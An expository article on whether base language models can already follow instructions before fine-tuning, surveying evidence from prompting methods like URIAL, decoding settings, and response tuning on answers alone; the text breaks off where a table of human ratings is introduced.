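# Whether instruction following is latent in pretrained models before any fine-tuning

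## Base models, instruction tuning and what "latent" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable a piece of text is. Developers usually turn one into a chat assistant in two stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict a very large body of text, mostly from the web, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on far less data, then turns the base model into one that answers questions and carries out requests. A base model often does neither, because it continues the text it is given, and an answer is only one possible continuation. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) still describes base models as unable to follow arbitrary instructions out of the box, even though pretraining data now often includes instructions with their answers.

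Instruction tuning is so small compared with pretraining that it may not teach the ability to follow instructions at all. A base model may already have this ability in some sense, but only latently, meaning that it is present but does not show under ordinary prompting. If so, a developer who fine-tunes a base model for one narrow task may unintentionally produce a general instruction follower. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, advise such developers to test their models for safety as they would test a general-purpose chatbot.

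### Predicting text and answering requests

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, write the probability of a text x with tokens s₁ to sₙ as a product:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters so that real text gets a higher probability. To generate text, a program uses the probabilities to pick the next token, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure handles a request the same way as any other text.

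On a web page, the line "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" might stand above a recipe. It might also be part of a list of requests, and then the best continuation is something like "Give me a recipe for cake", the example that Hewitt and colleagues use. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives a real case. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model, wrote four more requests, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, explained why in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." A list of similar requests is quite a good guess about a web page, so GPT-3's failure to answer is no evidence that it couldn't have answered.

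The output also depends on how the program picks tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Suppose that after the tiramisu line a base model gives a 40% probability to a token that opens another request and 30% to one that opens a recipe. Greedy decoding will produce the other request every time, and sampling will start a recipe in about three tries out of ten. Hewitt and colleagues decode greedily because they want to know when following the instruction is the most likely continuation at each step, not just a possible one.

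### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on pairs of an instruction and a good response. For k such pairs, training looks for the parameters that minimize

(1/k) × Σᵢ −log p(responseᵢ | instructionᵢ)

where the sum runs over all k pairs. The quantity −log p is zero when the model gives the response a probability of 1, and it grows as the probability falls. Since the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, the penalty is a sum over them: a token at 50% adds about 0.7, a token at 1% adds about 4.6. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) gives the same loss under its usual name, the negative log-likelihood of the completion.

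Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but counts it only on the response. The data also differ, since a good answer follows every instruction. Radford and colleagues based an early argument for latent abilities on the shared loss. If a body of text contains tasks written out with their answers, the loss on the answers is part of the loss on the text, so a model that predicted the whole text as well as possible would also predict the answers as well as possible. They called the setting "slightly toy" and found that learning in it was much slower than with explicit supervision. The argument also covers only requests that are followed by answers. When a request stands alone, even a perfect predictor of web text might continue with another request.

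The network also needs a signal that the instruction has ended. A chat template supplies one by putting fixed markers around each speaker's words. In the template of Hewitt and colleagues, one marker opens the user's turn, which contains the instruction, and another opens the assistant's turn, which contains the response and an end-of-text token. After tuning, the assistant's marker signals that an answer comes next, which a bare line on a web page never does. The words "user" and "assistant" could themselves hint at this, so Hewitt and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with the letters A and B instead and got nearly the same result.

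### How the question arose

The question dates from older models such as GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI announced in February 2019. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company trained it simply to predict the next word in 40GB of internet text. GPT-2 could nevertheless do some tasks when given a cue. When Radford and colleagues put "TL;DR:" after a news article, it produced a rough summary. Without the cue, the average score for overlap with reference summaries dropped from 21.4 to 15.0. They still judged GPT-2's performance without task-specific training "far from use-able".

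GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and did much better, especially when the prompt included demonstrations, which are worked examples of the task. Picking up a task from the prompt in this way is called in-context learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 scored 64.3% on the trivia test TriviaQA with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with many. On other tasks, it did far worse with an instruction alone than with demonstrations. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) suggests this may be because a prompt without demonstrations looks too little like pretraining text. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) adds that prompting needed a large model and was sensitive to wording.

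Three projects then trained models specifically to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues, at Google, rewrote more than 60 datasets as instructions and tuned a base model of 137 billion parameters on them to make FLAN. FLAN beat GPT-3 prompted without demonstrations on 20 of 25 datasets, all from kinds of task left out of the tuning. Sanh and colleagues made T0 in a similar way from a model of 11 billion parameters, and it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used people's actual requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They tuned GPT-3 on responses written by hired labelers, then used reinforcement learning to push it toward outputs that labelers ranked highly. Labelers preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. The figure was still 71% when GPT-3 had demonstrations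 in its prompt, so prompting achieved some of what tuning did but far from all of it.

OpenAI wrote at the time that one could think of the training as something that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. A small budget limits how much a model can newly learn, but it doesn't measure what the base model could already do. Two studies from 2024 came closer to measuring that. According to *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), they found that instruction tuning mostly changes style and that the knowledge in the answers comes from the base model. The dispute, however, is about whether a base model that knows how to make tiramisu will write down the recipe when asked.

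### Four tests of "latent"

Whether a model has an ability depends on what counts as evidence of it. Researchers have accepted four kinds of evidence, and the tiramisu request can illustrate them all.

The most demanding test is to give the base model a bare instruction, such as "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", and see whether it writes a recipe. A model that passes already follows instructions, so the ability is not latent. GPT-2 failed badly in *The Turking Test* (Efrat and Levy, 2020). When told to write, for instance, the fourth word of a sentence, it was right 2% of the time. It was also given the guidelines that crowd workers had followed to write examples for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Only 0.4% of its outputs were acceptable, and in 19% it wrote more guidelines. The marking was lenient, because irrelevant text after a right answer did not count against GPT-2 and the paper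 reported results from whichever decoding method worked better. With greedy decoding, GPT-2 got nothing right on the crowd-work tasks.

For newer models the usual measure is a win rate, the share of test instructions on which a judge, now usually a language model, prefers one model's response to another's. Hewitt and colleagues use AlpacaEval, which provides the instructions and a language-model judge and corrects for response length. They compare each model with an instruction-tuned version of the same base model, so equal quality would give a win rate of 50%. The base models Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B-Feb2024 won 2.4% and 4.7% of the time. In the researchers' experience, outputs typical of base models have win rates in the low single digits, while a model with reasonable responses gets above 10%. A low win rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model fails to follow instructions, because a model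 could answer every request and still almost never win if its responses were always slightly worse than its opponent's.

An easier test keeps the parameters fixed but lets the experimenter choose the prompt or the decoding method. In the tiramisu example, the experimenter could put another request and its answer before the original line, so that an answer is the natural continuation. GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" and GPT-3 with demonstrations pass this test, but it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from the prompt. If the experimenter writes "Tiramisu. Ingredients:", a recipe will probably follow, but the prompt no longer contains an instruction. Demonstrations raise the same doubt to a lesser degree, since they show the model what an answer looks like and may also show it the task.

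Another test compares the probabilities of responses without generating any. Given a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model passes if it assigns a higher probability to a good recipe than to a good answer to an unrelated instruction, such as an explanation of the moon landing. Over many such pairs, Hewitt and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B passed 80.4% of the time and OLMo-7B-Feb2024 74.5%, where chance is 50%. Their instruction-tuned versions did no better, at 77.4% and 74.3%. A base model can pass and still never write the recipe, because both answers may be very improbable and another continuation, such as "Give me a recipe for cake", more probable than either. The result shows that pretraining links requests to their answers. It is less clear whether that link goes beyond shared words, since a tiramisu recipe shares the word "tiramisu" with the request and an account of the moon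 landing doesn't. Comparing the recipe with a history of tiramisu would be a harder test.

The weakest sense of "latent" allows a change to the model itself, provided the change is small and has nothing to do with following instructions in general. For example, if a base model fine-tuned only on poems gives a recipe when asked for tiramisu, the recipe must have come from pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 571 poems, and its win rate rose from 2.4% to 22.9%. But the fine-tuned model is no longer the base model, and how unrelated its training was to instructions is a matter of degree, since each poem followed an instruction of the form "Write a poem called X".

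These four senses run from strong to weak by how much the model does without fine-tuning, but a result on one test does not determine the results on the others. For example, a model might rank the recipe first and yet answer no better after a particular bit of training.

### Classifiers, and abilities that are lost or only unused

We can also ask whether a language model can still follow instructions after fine-tuning for another task. If a developer trains it into a classifier, which gives each input one of a fixed set of labels, the answer depends on how the developer built the classifier.

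One way to train a model to label text is to keep its ordinary output layer and train it to write a label word such as "True" or "False". In GPT-2, this layer turns 1,600 internal numbers into 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, so the model can still write any other word. If the text to be labelled contains the line "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", the model could in principle write the recipe, and a reader could see that it had followed the instruction.

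Often, however, the model doesn't generate any text. The program compares only the probabilities of the label words and picks the higher one, a procedure that Wei and colleagues call rank classification. They note that the many other ways of saying "yes" can draw probability away from the word itself. Even if the most likely continuation by far were something unrelated, such as a recipe, the result wouldn't show it. This method can detect instruction following only through the choice of label, for instance when adding "answer False" to the text changes the answer to False.

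The other way is to replace the output layer with a new one trained to give one score per label. With two labels, the model has only two possible outputs, so it can't write a recipe if told to. A changed label is again the only visible sign that the model followed an instruction, and it is ambiguous, because the word "False" might push the score toward False without the model treating the sentence as an order. An experimenter would have to check that "do not answer False" has a different effect.

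When a classifier no longer produces a tiramisu recipe on request, the ability may be lost or only unused. It is lost if training destroyed whatever produced the recipes, and unused if that machinery is intact but something else keeps it from affecting the output. An ability is most clearly unused when the developer replaced the output layer and froze all the other parameters, because restoring the old layer recovers the original model exactly. If training also changed the rest of the network, restoring the old layer is not guaranteed to recover the original model.

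Scores alone rarely show whether fine-tuning has removed a model's ability to follow instructions or merely given it a habit of answering in another form. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns that models fine-tuned on highly specialized tasks "predictably lose flexibility", which could describe either. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports on two chat models that were fine-tuned further, some versions on text and some on images. Instruction-following scores fell in nearly all of them, as they would in either case.

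One way to test for a latent ability is to restore the right form of output, but this can overstate what a model can do. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested T0 on classification tasks and found that it gave a valid label only 64.6% of the time. When they restricted its output to the label words, its accuracy rose from 34.0% to 51.3%. Random choice among the labels scores about 43% on these tasks. If the invalid answers were spread evenly across the tasks, replacing them with guesses would have produced about 15 of the 17 points without any hidden ability. A better check is to measure how much retraining it takes to restore the behavior, and compare that with how much it takes to teach the same behavior to a similar model that never had it.

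## Prompting a base model with three examples, or with none

With the right prompt, a base model can act as an assistant without any change to its parameters. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) presents such a prompt, called URIAL, which is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every request. It begins with rules, for example that the assistant is helpful and honest, gives detailed answers and may decline controversial topics. Three examples follow, each with a question headed "Query" and a reply headed "Answer". The user's request comes last, and the base model writes the reply under the final "Answer".

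The questions in the three demonstrations are about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. Lin and colleagues wrote the replies in the style of ChatGPT, with a greeting, a numbered list where one fits, and a friendly close. The reply to the torture question is a refusal with a suggestion to talk to someone trustworthy.

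This style accounts for much of URIAL's success. GPT-4 graded replies to 1,000 test instructions from 1 to 5 on several qualities. For helpfulness, Llama-2-7B scored 3.05 when the prompt contained only a template around the request, 3.32 with plainly written demonstrations and 4.22 with URIAL. Its tuned chat version scored 4.10. Plain demonstrations also show that a reply follows a request, but they produced only a small part of the gain. Replies averaged 87 words with plain demonstrations and 200 with URIAL, so URIAL's higher score probably reflects fuller replies more than a switch from ignoring requests to answering them.

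Stronger base models did even better. Averaged over six qualities, Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, and its official tuned version scored 4.44. Llama-2-70B scored 4.74 with URIAL, and its official tuned version scored 4.67.

### Where base and tuned models choose different tokens

Lin and colleagues got the idea for URIAL from comparing base and tuned models token by token. They had a tuned model answer each instruction by greedy decoding. At every position, they gave the base model the instruction and the response so far, then checked how it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, that token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%.

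The two models mostly agreed on the tokens that carried facts. They disagreed largely over words such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "cannot" and "sorry", which set the tone, structure the answer or introduce a refusal. They disagreed most often near the start of a response. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant, and that the base model already has the knowledge it needs to follow instructions.

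But in this comparison the base model always continued text that the tuned model had begun, so it never had to start an answer itself. After "Thank you for asking! The", an answer is the natural continuation. On its own, the base model might have opened with another question and never reached those positions. Some of the tokens on which the two models differ also affect more than style, since "cannot" in the right place turns compliance into refusal.

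Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. They had the base model write solutions, but inserted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. On 120 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, this raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the way to the trained model's 19.3%. Responses nearly doubled in length. Forcing only the base model's opening word, "Alright", gave an accuracy of 13.2%.

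This was training in mathematics, so the figures don't carry over to instruction tuning. They do show that two models can agree on 96% of tokens and still differ greatly in what they achieve. They also fit the idea of a latent ability, because the base model could make good use of the borrowed tokens. But it could not supply them itself. When the program inserted the base model's own first choice at those positions, after the same opening word, accuracy reached only 14.7%.

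### A wider test with two turns

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on more base models. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that each come with a follow-up. GPT-4 grades both answers from 1 to 10. These are some of the scores:

| Base model | URIAL, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Tuned version, first turn | Tuned version, second turn |
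|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 5.55 | 8.06 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned version on the first turn only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, two of the models that Lin and colleagues had used. The demonstrations may suit those models, as Zhao and colleagues suggest. Improved tuning is another reason URIAL did not win on the other models. From one version of Mistral-7B to the next, the tuned model's first-turn score rose by 0.75 points, while the base model's score with URIAL fell by 0.50.

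GPT-4-Base, the untuned form of GPT-4, scored within a point of the tuned model on the first turn but four points below it on the second, a follow-up question. Zhao and colleagues blamed the demonstrations, which all end after one reply. The base model is unlikely to lack the ability, since weaker models with URIAL did better on the second turn. When the researchers added a follow-up question and answer to each demonstration, the second-turn score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, but Mistral-7B-v0.2 gained only 0.13 points. The best prompts they found, which had three more two-turn examples under a separate heading, reached 6.71 for Llama and 6.31 for Mistral, still about a point below the tuned versions.

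### No examples at all

Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding with URIAL, which is the same as setting the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how random sampling is. At 1, the program samples tokens with the model's own probabilities, and lower values favor the probable tokens more. The URIAL code also applies a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared.

Zhao and colleagues found that these settings alone brought base models close to the scores they reached with URIAL. On the first turn of MT-Bench, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored about 6.5 without examples and 7.0 with URIAL, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 and 6.95. The base model's score depended heavily on the temperature when the prompt had no examples, but nearly all settings gave similar results with URIAL. The tuned model did about equally well under all of them.

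A variant of the earlier tiramisu example shows how sampling can hide a response. Suppose the base model gives a 40% probability to a token that opens a recipe and 5% each to twelve tokens that open something else. Greedy decoding will always open a recipe, while sampling at temperature 1 will do so in 40% of tries. If each later token has a 3% chance of being an odd choice that derails the text, a 100-token recipe, once begun, reaches its end with a probability of 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Only about 2% of samples therefore contain a complete recipe. Greedy decoding never makes the odd choices, so it can write the whole recipe.

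Suppose tuning raises the probability of the opening to 95% and cuts the later risk to 0.1% per token. Sampling will then produce a complete recipe in 86% of tries, although the greedy output is unchanged. Someone who looked only at samples would think tuning had taught the model to answer.

Real models change in this direction. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the branching factor, the effective number of next tokens a model chooses among. It is e raised to the average entropy per token, so an equal choice among n tokens has a branching factor of n. For the first token of the invented recipe, it falls from 8.7 to 1.4 if the remaining 5% is spread evenly over the same twelve tokens. In the Llama models the paper tested, tuning divided the branching factor by two to five overall, and lowered it from as much as 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. Starting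 a base model's response with a short assistant-style opening also narrowed its choices.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, traced this narrowing to instruction tuning in particular. They asked models to draw random answers from a stated distribution, and gradually added the difference between the tuned and base parameters to the base model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of the most likely answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95. A version further pretrained on code sampled about as well as the base model.

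The MT-Bench result should still be interpreted cautiously. Greedy decoding can also miss an answer the model could give, when another opening is slightly more probable. The repetition penalty may also have helped for reasons that have little to do with random sampling. In common implementations it also covers words in the prompt, which discourages the model from repeating the question, one of the failures Lin and colleagues describe in base models. Zhao and colleagues also ran the test without the penalty, and the base model's score still depended on the other settings.

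Both base models look much weaker on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares each response with one from GPT-4-Turbo. With no examples, each won only about 3% of the time. One randomly chosen demonstration raised this to 12.0% for Mistral-7B-v0.2 and 8.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The two benchmarks don't conflict, because a model can answer every request and still lose most comparisons. The average of 6.5 on the other benchmark suggests that the models ignored few requests. If a third of the answers had earned the minimum of 1, the others would have needed an average above 9. So these base models probably answered most of the questions, but not very well.

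Decoding matters less for some newer models. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base solved 71.8% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, with greedy decoding and 71.1% with sampling at temperature 0.6. More elaborate methods have had mixed results. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a method that favors responses with a high overall probability under the base model, and reports that the base model then reasons about as well as one trained by reinforcement learning. When Zhang and colleagues tried the method, it added two to four points over ordinary sampling on MATH-500, far less than reinforcement learning did, and brought no consistent gain on the AIME.

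### What the demonstrations contribute

If a base model can answer without examples, the examples need not teach it the task. To find out what they do, Zhao and colleagues removed the questions or the answers from URIAL's examples, or paired questions with the wrong answers. They tested these changes on URIAL's three examples and on a set of six that added three well-chosen ones. The table gives first-turn scores on MT-Bench.

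| Demonstrations in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2, three | Llama-3.1-8B, three | Mistral-7B-v0.2, six | Llama-3.1-8B, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Answers shifted by one question | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Wrong answers of the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
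| Wrong answers of other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |

With three examples in the prompt, answers alone brought more than 80% of the gain from correct question-answer pairs. Answers alone show what a good reply looks like but not how it relates to a question, so the base models must have learned that link in pretraining. With six examples, answers alone brought only about half of the gain, so correct pairs do add something. An and Kim, who also trained models on answers without instructions, tested prompts of this kind too.

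Mismatched pairs gave worse results than no examples in nearly every case. Random labels in the demonstrations do little damage in classification tasks, but here the mismatched pairs seem to lead a base model to produce replies unrelated to their questions. Its usual tendency to match the reply to the question is apparently easy to override. Style also mattered. With three examples, wrong answers from the same category, such as one coding answer in place of another, did much less harm than answers from other categories. URIAL's rules made no clear difference.

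Example questions without answers lowered the scores of base models, and the score of the tuned version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 fell even more, from 7.92 to 4.29. The tuned model sometimes answered all the questions in the prompt, including the examples, instead of just the last one.

### More examples, or fine-tuning on the same ones

Correct pairs help, but adding more of them did not close the gap to tuned models in tests by Zhao and colleagues. They drew examples at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 instructions with high-quality responses, and put up to 50 into the prompt of Mistral-7B-v0.2 and up to 250 into that of Llama-3.1-8B. First-turn scores rose at first but levelled off after 10 to 30 examples, below those of the tuned versions. Second-turn scores fell as examples were added, to below those of the base models with no examples. Summarization and translation, by contrast, continue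 to improve with many examples.

Choosing the examples well helped more than adding more of them. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth example after URIAL's three. The best one raised Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61, and two more examples raised it to 7.81. But they chose the examples by their scores on the same benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the same three prompts raised the model's win rate from 7.3% to between 8.2% and 8.6%, and two of them did worse than plain URIAL on Mistral-7B-v0.2.

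The researchers also fine-tuned both models on SkillMix examples to compare fine-tuning with prompting on the same data. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods gave almost the same first-turn scores with up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning scored higher with more. Llama-3.1-8B did better with prompting when there were 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match the best prompt. On the second turn, fine-tuning scored higher for both models, even though SkillMix contains only single exchanges. A fine-tuned model evidently carries over what it learned to a longer conversation, while a prompted one copies the form of its examples more literally.

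Zhao and colleagues fed Mistral-7B-v0.2 the same responses with and without URIAL in the prompt. URIAL changed the model's token probabilities over the first few tokens but had almost no effect after that. Fine-tuning on three examples changed the probabilities throughout the response.

### Bare instructions in 2025 and 2026

Some recent base models need neither examples nor a special format to answer questions. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base models 500 mathematics questions without examples or a template, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output answered the question or continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered 100% of the time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, but both it and the Llama model answered more often with a template that introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant.

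Adding material to the prompt could lower accuracy. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of MATH-500 from the bare questions, 61.6% with four demonstrations, and none with the conversation template. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model's pretraining data contained questions joined directly to their answers. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 base models also follow an instruction to put the final answer in a box, and offers a similar explanation.

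A base model that follows one kind of instruction may fail at another. Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 71% of MATH-500 from a prompt that asked for a boxed answer. But in *TeochewBench* (2026), which tests translation from Teochew, a Chinese language, it often repeated the prompt or wrote the same tags over and over, and it scored 3.28 on a measure of overlap with reference translations. Qwen3.5-4B-Base, from the next generation, scored 47.98 on the same instructions, close to its tuned version's 51.86.

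Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, found that base models outperformed tuned ones. On grade-school mathematics problems given without examples, the base model Llama-3-70B solved 90.8% and its tuned version about 58%. However, a problem counted as solved if any of 20 tries was right. The base model's tries each started from a different one of its most probable first tokens, while the tuned model's were ordinary samples, which tend to resemble one another. The comparison shows that the base model could produce right answers, but not that it normally would.

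The usual test of whether a model follows precise instructions is IFEval, in which a program checks whether a response meets constraints such as a length limit, a required keyword or a format. Scores for base models are scarce. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) leaves out base models because they have no chat template. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) tested them with greedy decoding. The researchers pretrained a 4-billion-parameter model on web pages alone and released a version for each year. On average, the 2021 to 2024 versions met 28.0% of the individual constraints and met all the constraints in 15.4% of prompts. After instruction tuning, the figures were 37.9% and 23.1%.

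That is a small gain, given that about half of the tuning data consisted of exercises in following instructions precisely. The base model's score is also hard to interpret because a text that ignores the request can still satisfy some constraints by accident, such as by being short enough. Even a high score would be weak evidence of instruction following, since a response can contain every required keyword and still not help the person who asked.

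## Training on answers with the instructions removed

Fine-tuning on about a thousand examples can turn a base model into a usable assistant. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA-65B on 1,000 prompts, each paired with a good response. They took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow with their titles as prompts, and 150 stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum. They wrote another 200 pairs themselves and took 50 from a collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the responses all had roughly the style of a helpful assistant.

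Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged its response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, in 65%. The researchers also checked 50 of LIMA's responses and found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt. On 20 prompts of kinds absent from the training data, 16 responses met the requirements. LIMA could also hold a conversation, although it had trained only on single exchanges. It failed in 15 of 42 turns, and in 1 of 46 after the researchers added 30 dialogues to the training data.

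Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that tuning mainly teaches it a format for answering, a view they call the superficial alignment hypothesis. But their thousand pairs of requests and answers also show the model that a request calls for an answer and which answer suits which request. If a base model had already learned this in pretraining, tuning it on the answers alone would be enough.

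### Response tuning

Hewitt and colleagues tested this by training models on the LIMA responses without the prompts, a method they call response tuning. They used the version with the added dialogues, 1,030 examples in all. Each training text kept the chat template, but the user's turn was empty. Training minimized

(1/k) × Σᵢ −log p(responseᵢ | empty string)

Instruction tuning minimizes the same expression with instructionᵢ in place of the empty string. Both methods compute the loss only on the response, so they differ only in the text that comes before it.

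In principle, that difference is large. If a model has memorized all 1,030 responses and sees the instructions, it can give the right response a probability of 1 each time, for a loss of 0. Without the instructions, the best it can do is give each response a probability of 1/1,030, for a loss of log 1,030, or about 6.9. A model could reach this optimum and still answer every request with a random training response, such as an article about omelettes when someone asks for a tiramisu recipe. Response tuning teaches p(response), the overall distribution of good responses, but doesn't directly teach p(response | instruction).

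Hewitt tried response tuning, which trains a model on answers alone, during another project. It was an extreme case of bad instructions, included to confirm that it would fail, and Hewitt expected a nonsense model. Instead, averaged over five training runs, response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons with an instruction-tuned version of the same base model, and response-tuned OLMo-7B-Feb2024 won 43.7%. The untuned models had won 2.4% and 4.7%, respectively.

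With a win rate of 43.3%, the response-tuned Llama can't have ignored many requests. If it lost every comparison in which it ignored the request and won half of the others, it ignored about 13% of requests. If its answers to the other requests were slightly worse than its opponent's, it ignored fewer.

### Could the answers reveal their instructions?

This result is evidence that models learn the link between request and answer in pretraining only if the fine-tuning data didn't supply that link in some other way. The wording of the template can't explain much of the result, since the response-tuned Llama still won 41.8% of the time when the letters A and B replaced "user" and "assistant".

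A more serious possibility is that the responses themselves restate the missing instructions. One LIMA response opens by introducing a list of common concerns about tree planting and carbon offsets, which nearly repeats the question. Training on it teaches the model to follow a question with its answer, even though the user's turn is empty. Given a new request, the model could restate it and then continue from the restatement.

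To check this, Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 look for responses that begin by restating the instruction. It found 99 among the 1,030 and rewrote them without the restatement. They then trained OLMo on the edited data, with and without instructions, and the version trained without them won 43.3% of comparisons against the other. That is almost the same as before, although the results varied more between training runs.

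However, the check covers only the openings. Zhou and colleagues mention that many of the answers they wrote begin by acknowledging the question, which can be done without restating it. A reader can also tell what dish a recipe is for even without an introduction. A stronger check would use texts that don't answer any question.

An, Kim and Kim (2024) ran such a check in an independent study of response tuning, *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 excerpts from news articles. The model then responded appropriately to a wide range of instructions, in a concise style like that of the excerpts. GPT-4o had first edited the excerpts into the friendly tone of an assistant, but a passage about a new sculpture in Edinburgh, one of their examples, can hardly teach a model how to answer a request for a recipe.

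### How a model can rank answers well and not give them

If the responses didn't supply the link, the base model should already have it. Hewitt and colleagues tested this directly. They took two random pairs from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with machine-written responses, and checked whether

p(response | instruction) > p(response′ | instruction)

where response′ belongs to the other instruction. As mentioned earlier, Llama-2-7B passed this test 80.4% of the time and OLMo-7B-Feb2024 74.5%, and instruction tuning did not improve either score.

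A base model can pass this test and still not follow instructions. Suppose it can generate only three complete texts after "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", with the probabilities in the middle column.

| Text after the request | Base model | Both answers weighted 200 times |
|---|---|---|
| Another request | 97.98% | 19.5% |
| A tiramisu recipe | 2.00% | 79.7% |
| An account of the moon landing | 0.02% | 0.8% |

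The base model passes because it finds the recipe 100 times as probable as the account of the moon landing, but it will almost always write another request. Now suppose that response tuning multiplies the weight of every answer by 200, whatever the instruction, and that the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 100%. The recipe becomes the most probable text, and it is still 100 times as probable as the moon landing. Training has supplied a general preference for answers, while the choice between them comes from the base model. In symbols, for an instruction x and a text y,

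p_tuned(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x) × w(y)

where the weight w(y) depends only on the text. This is a simplified version of the explanation that Hewitt and colleagues suggest, and real training need not act so evenly. It does show why leaving the user's turn empty is harmless in a way that filling it with the wrong instructions might not be. Mismatched instructions would reward the model for disregarding the request, and mismatched examples in a prompt did lower base models' scores in the tests by Zhao and colleagues.

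The ranking scores may understate what base models have learned, because the comparison favors short responses. A right answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 50%, has a total probability of about 10⁻³⁰. A wrong answer of 10 tokens at 1% each has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so it ranks higher. Comparing the probability of the same response after two different requests would remove this effect. But as noted earlier, words shared by the request and the right response may be enough to rank that response higher, so training on instruction-response pairs could teach a model a good deal about the details of requests without raising its score.

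### Human ratings for four more models

An and colleagues applied response tuning to four base models, using the responses from Alpaca, LIMA and Dolly (a set of 15,000 pairs written by people). They left out the user's turn, so each training text began with the assistant's marker. Three students then rated responses to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions as excellent, sufficient or not acceptable. The table gives the share rated not acceptable after training on responses only and after training on full pairs.

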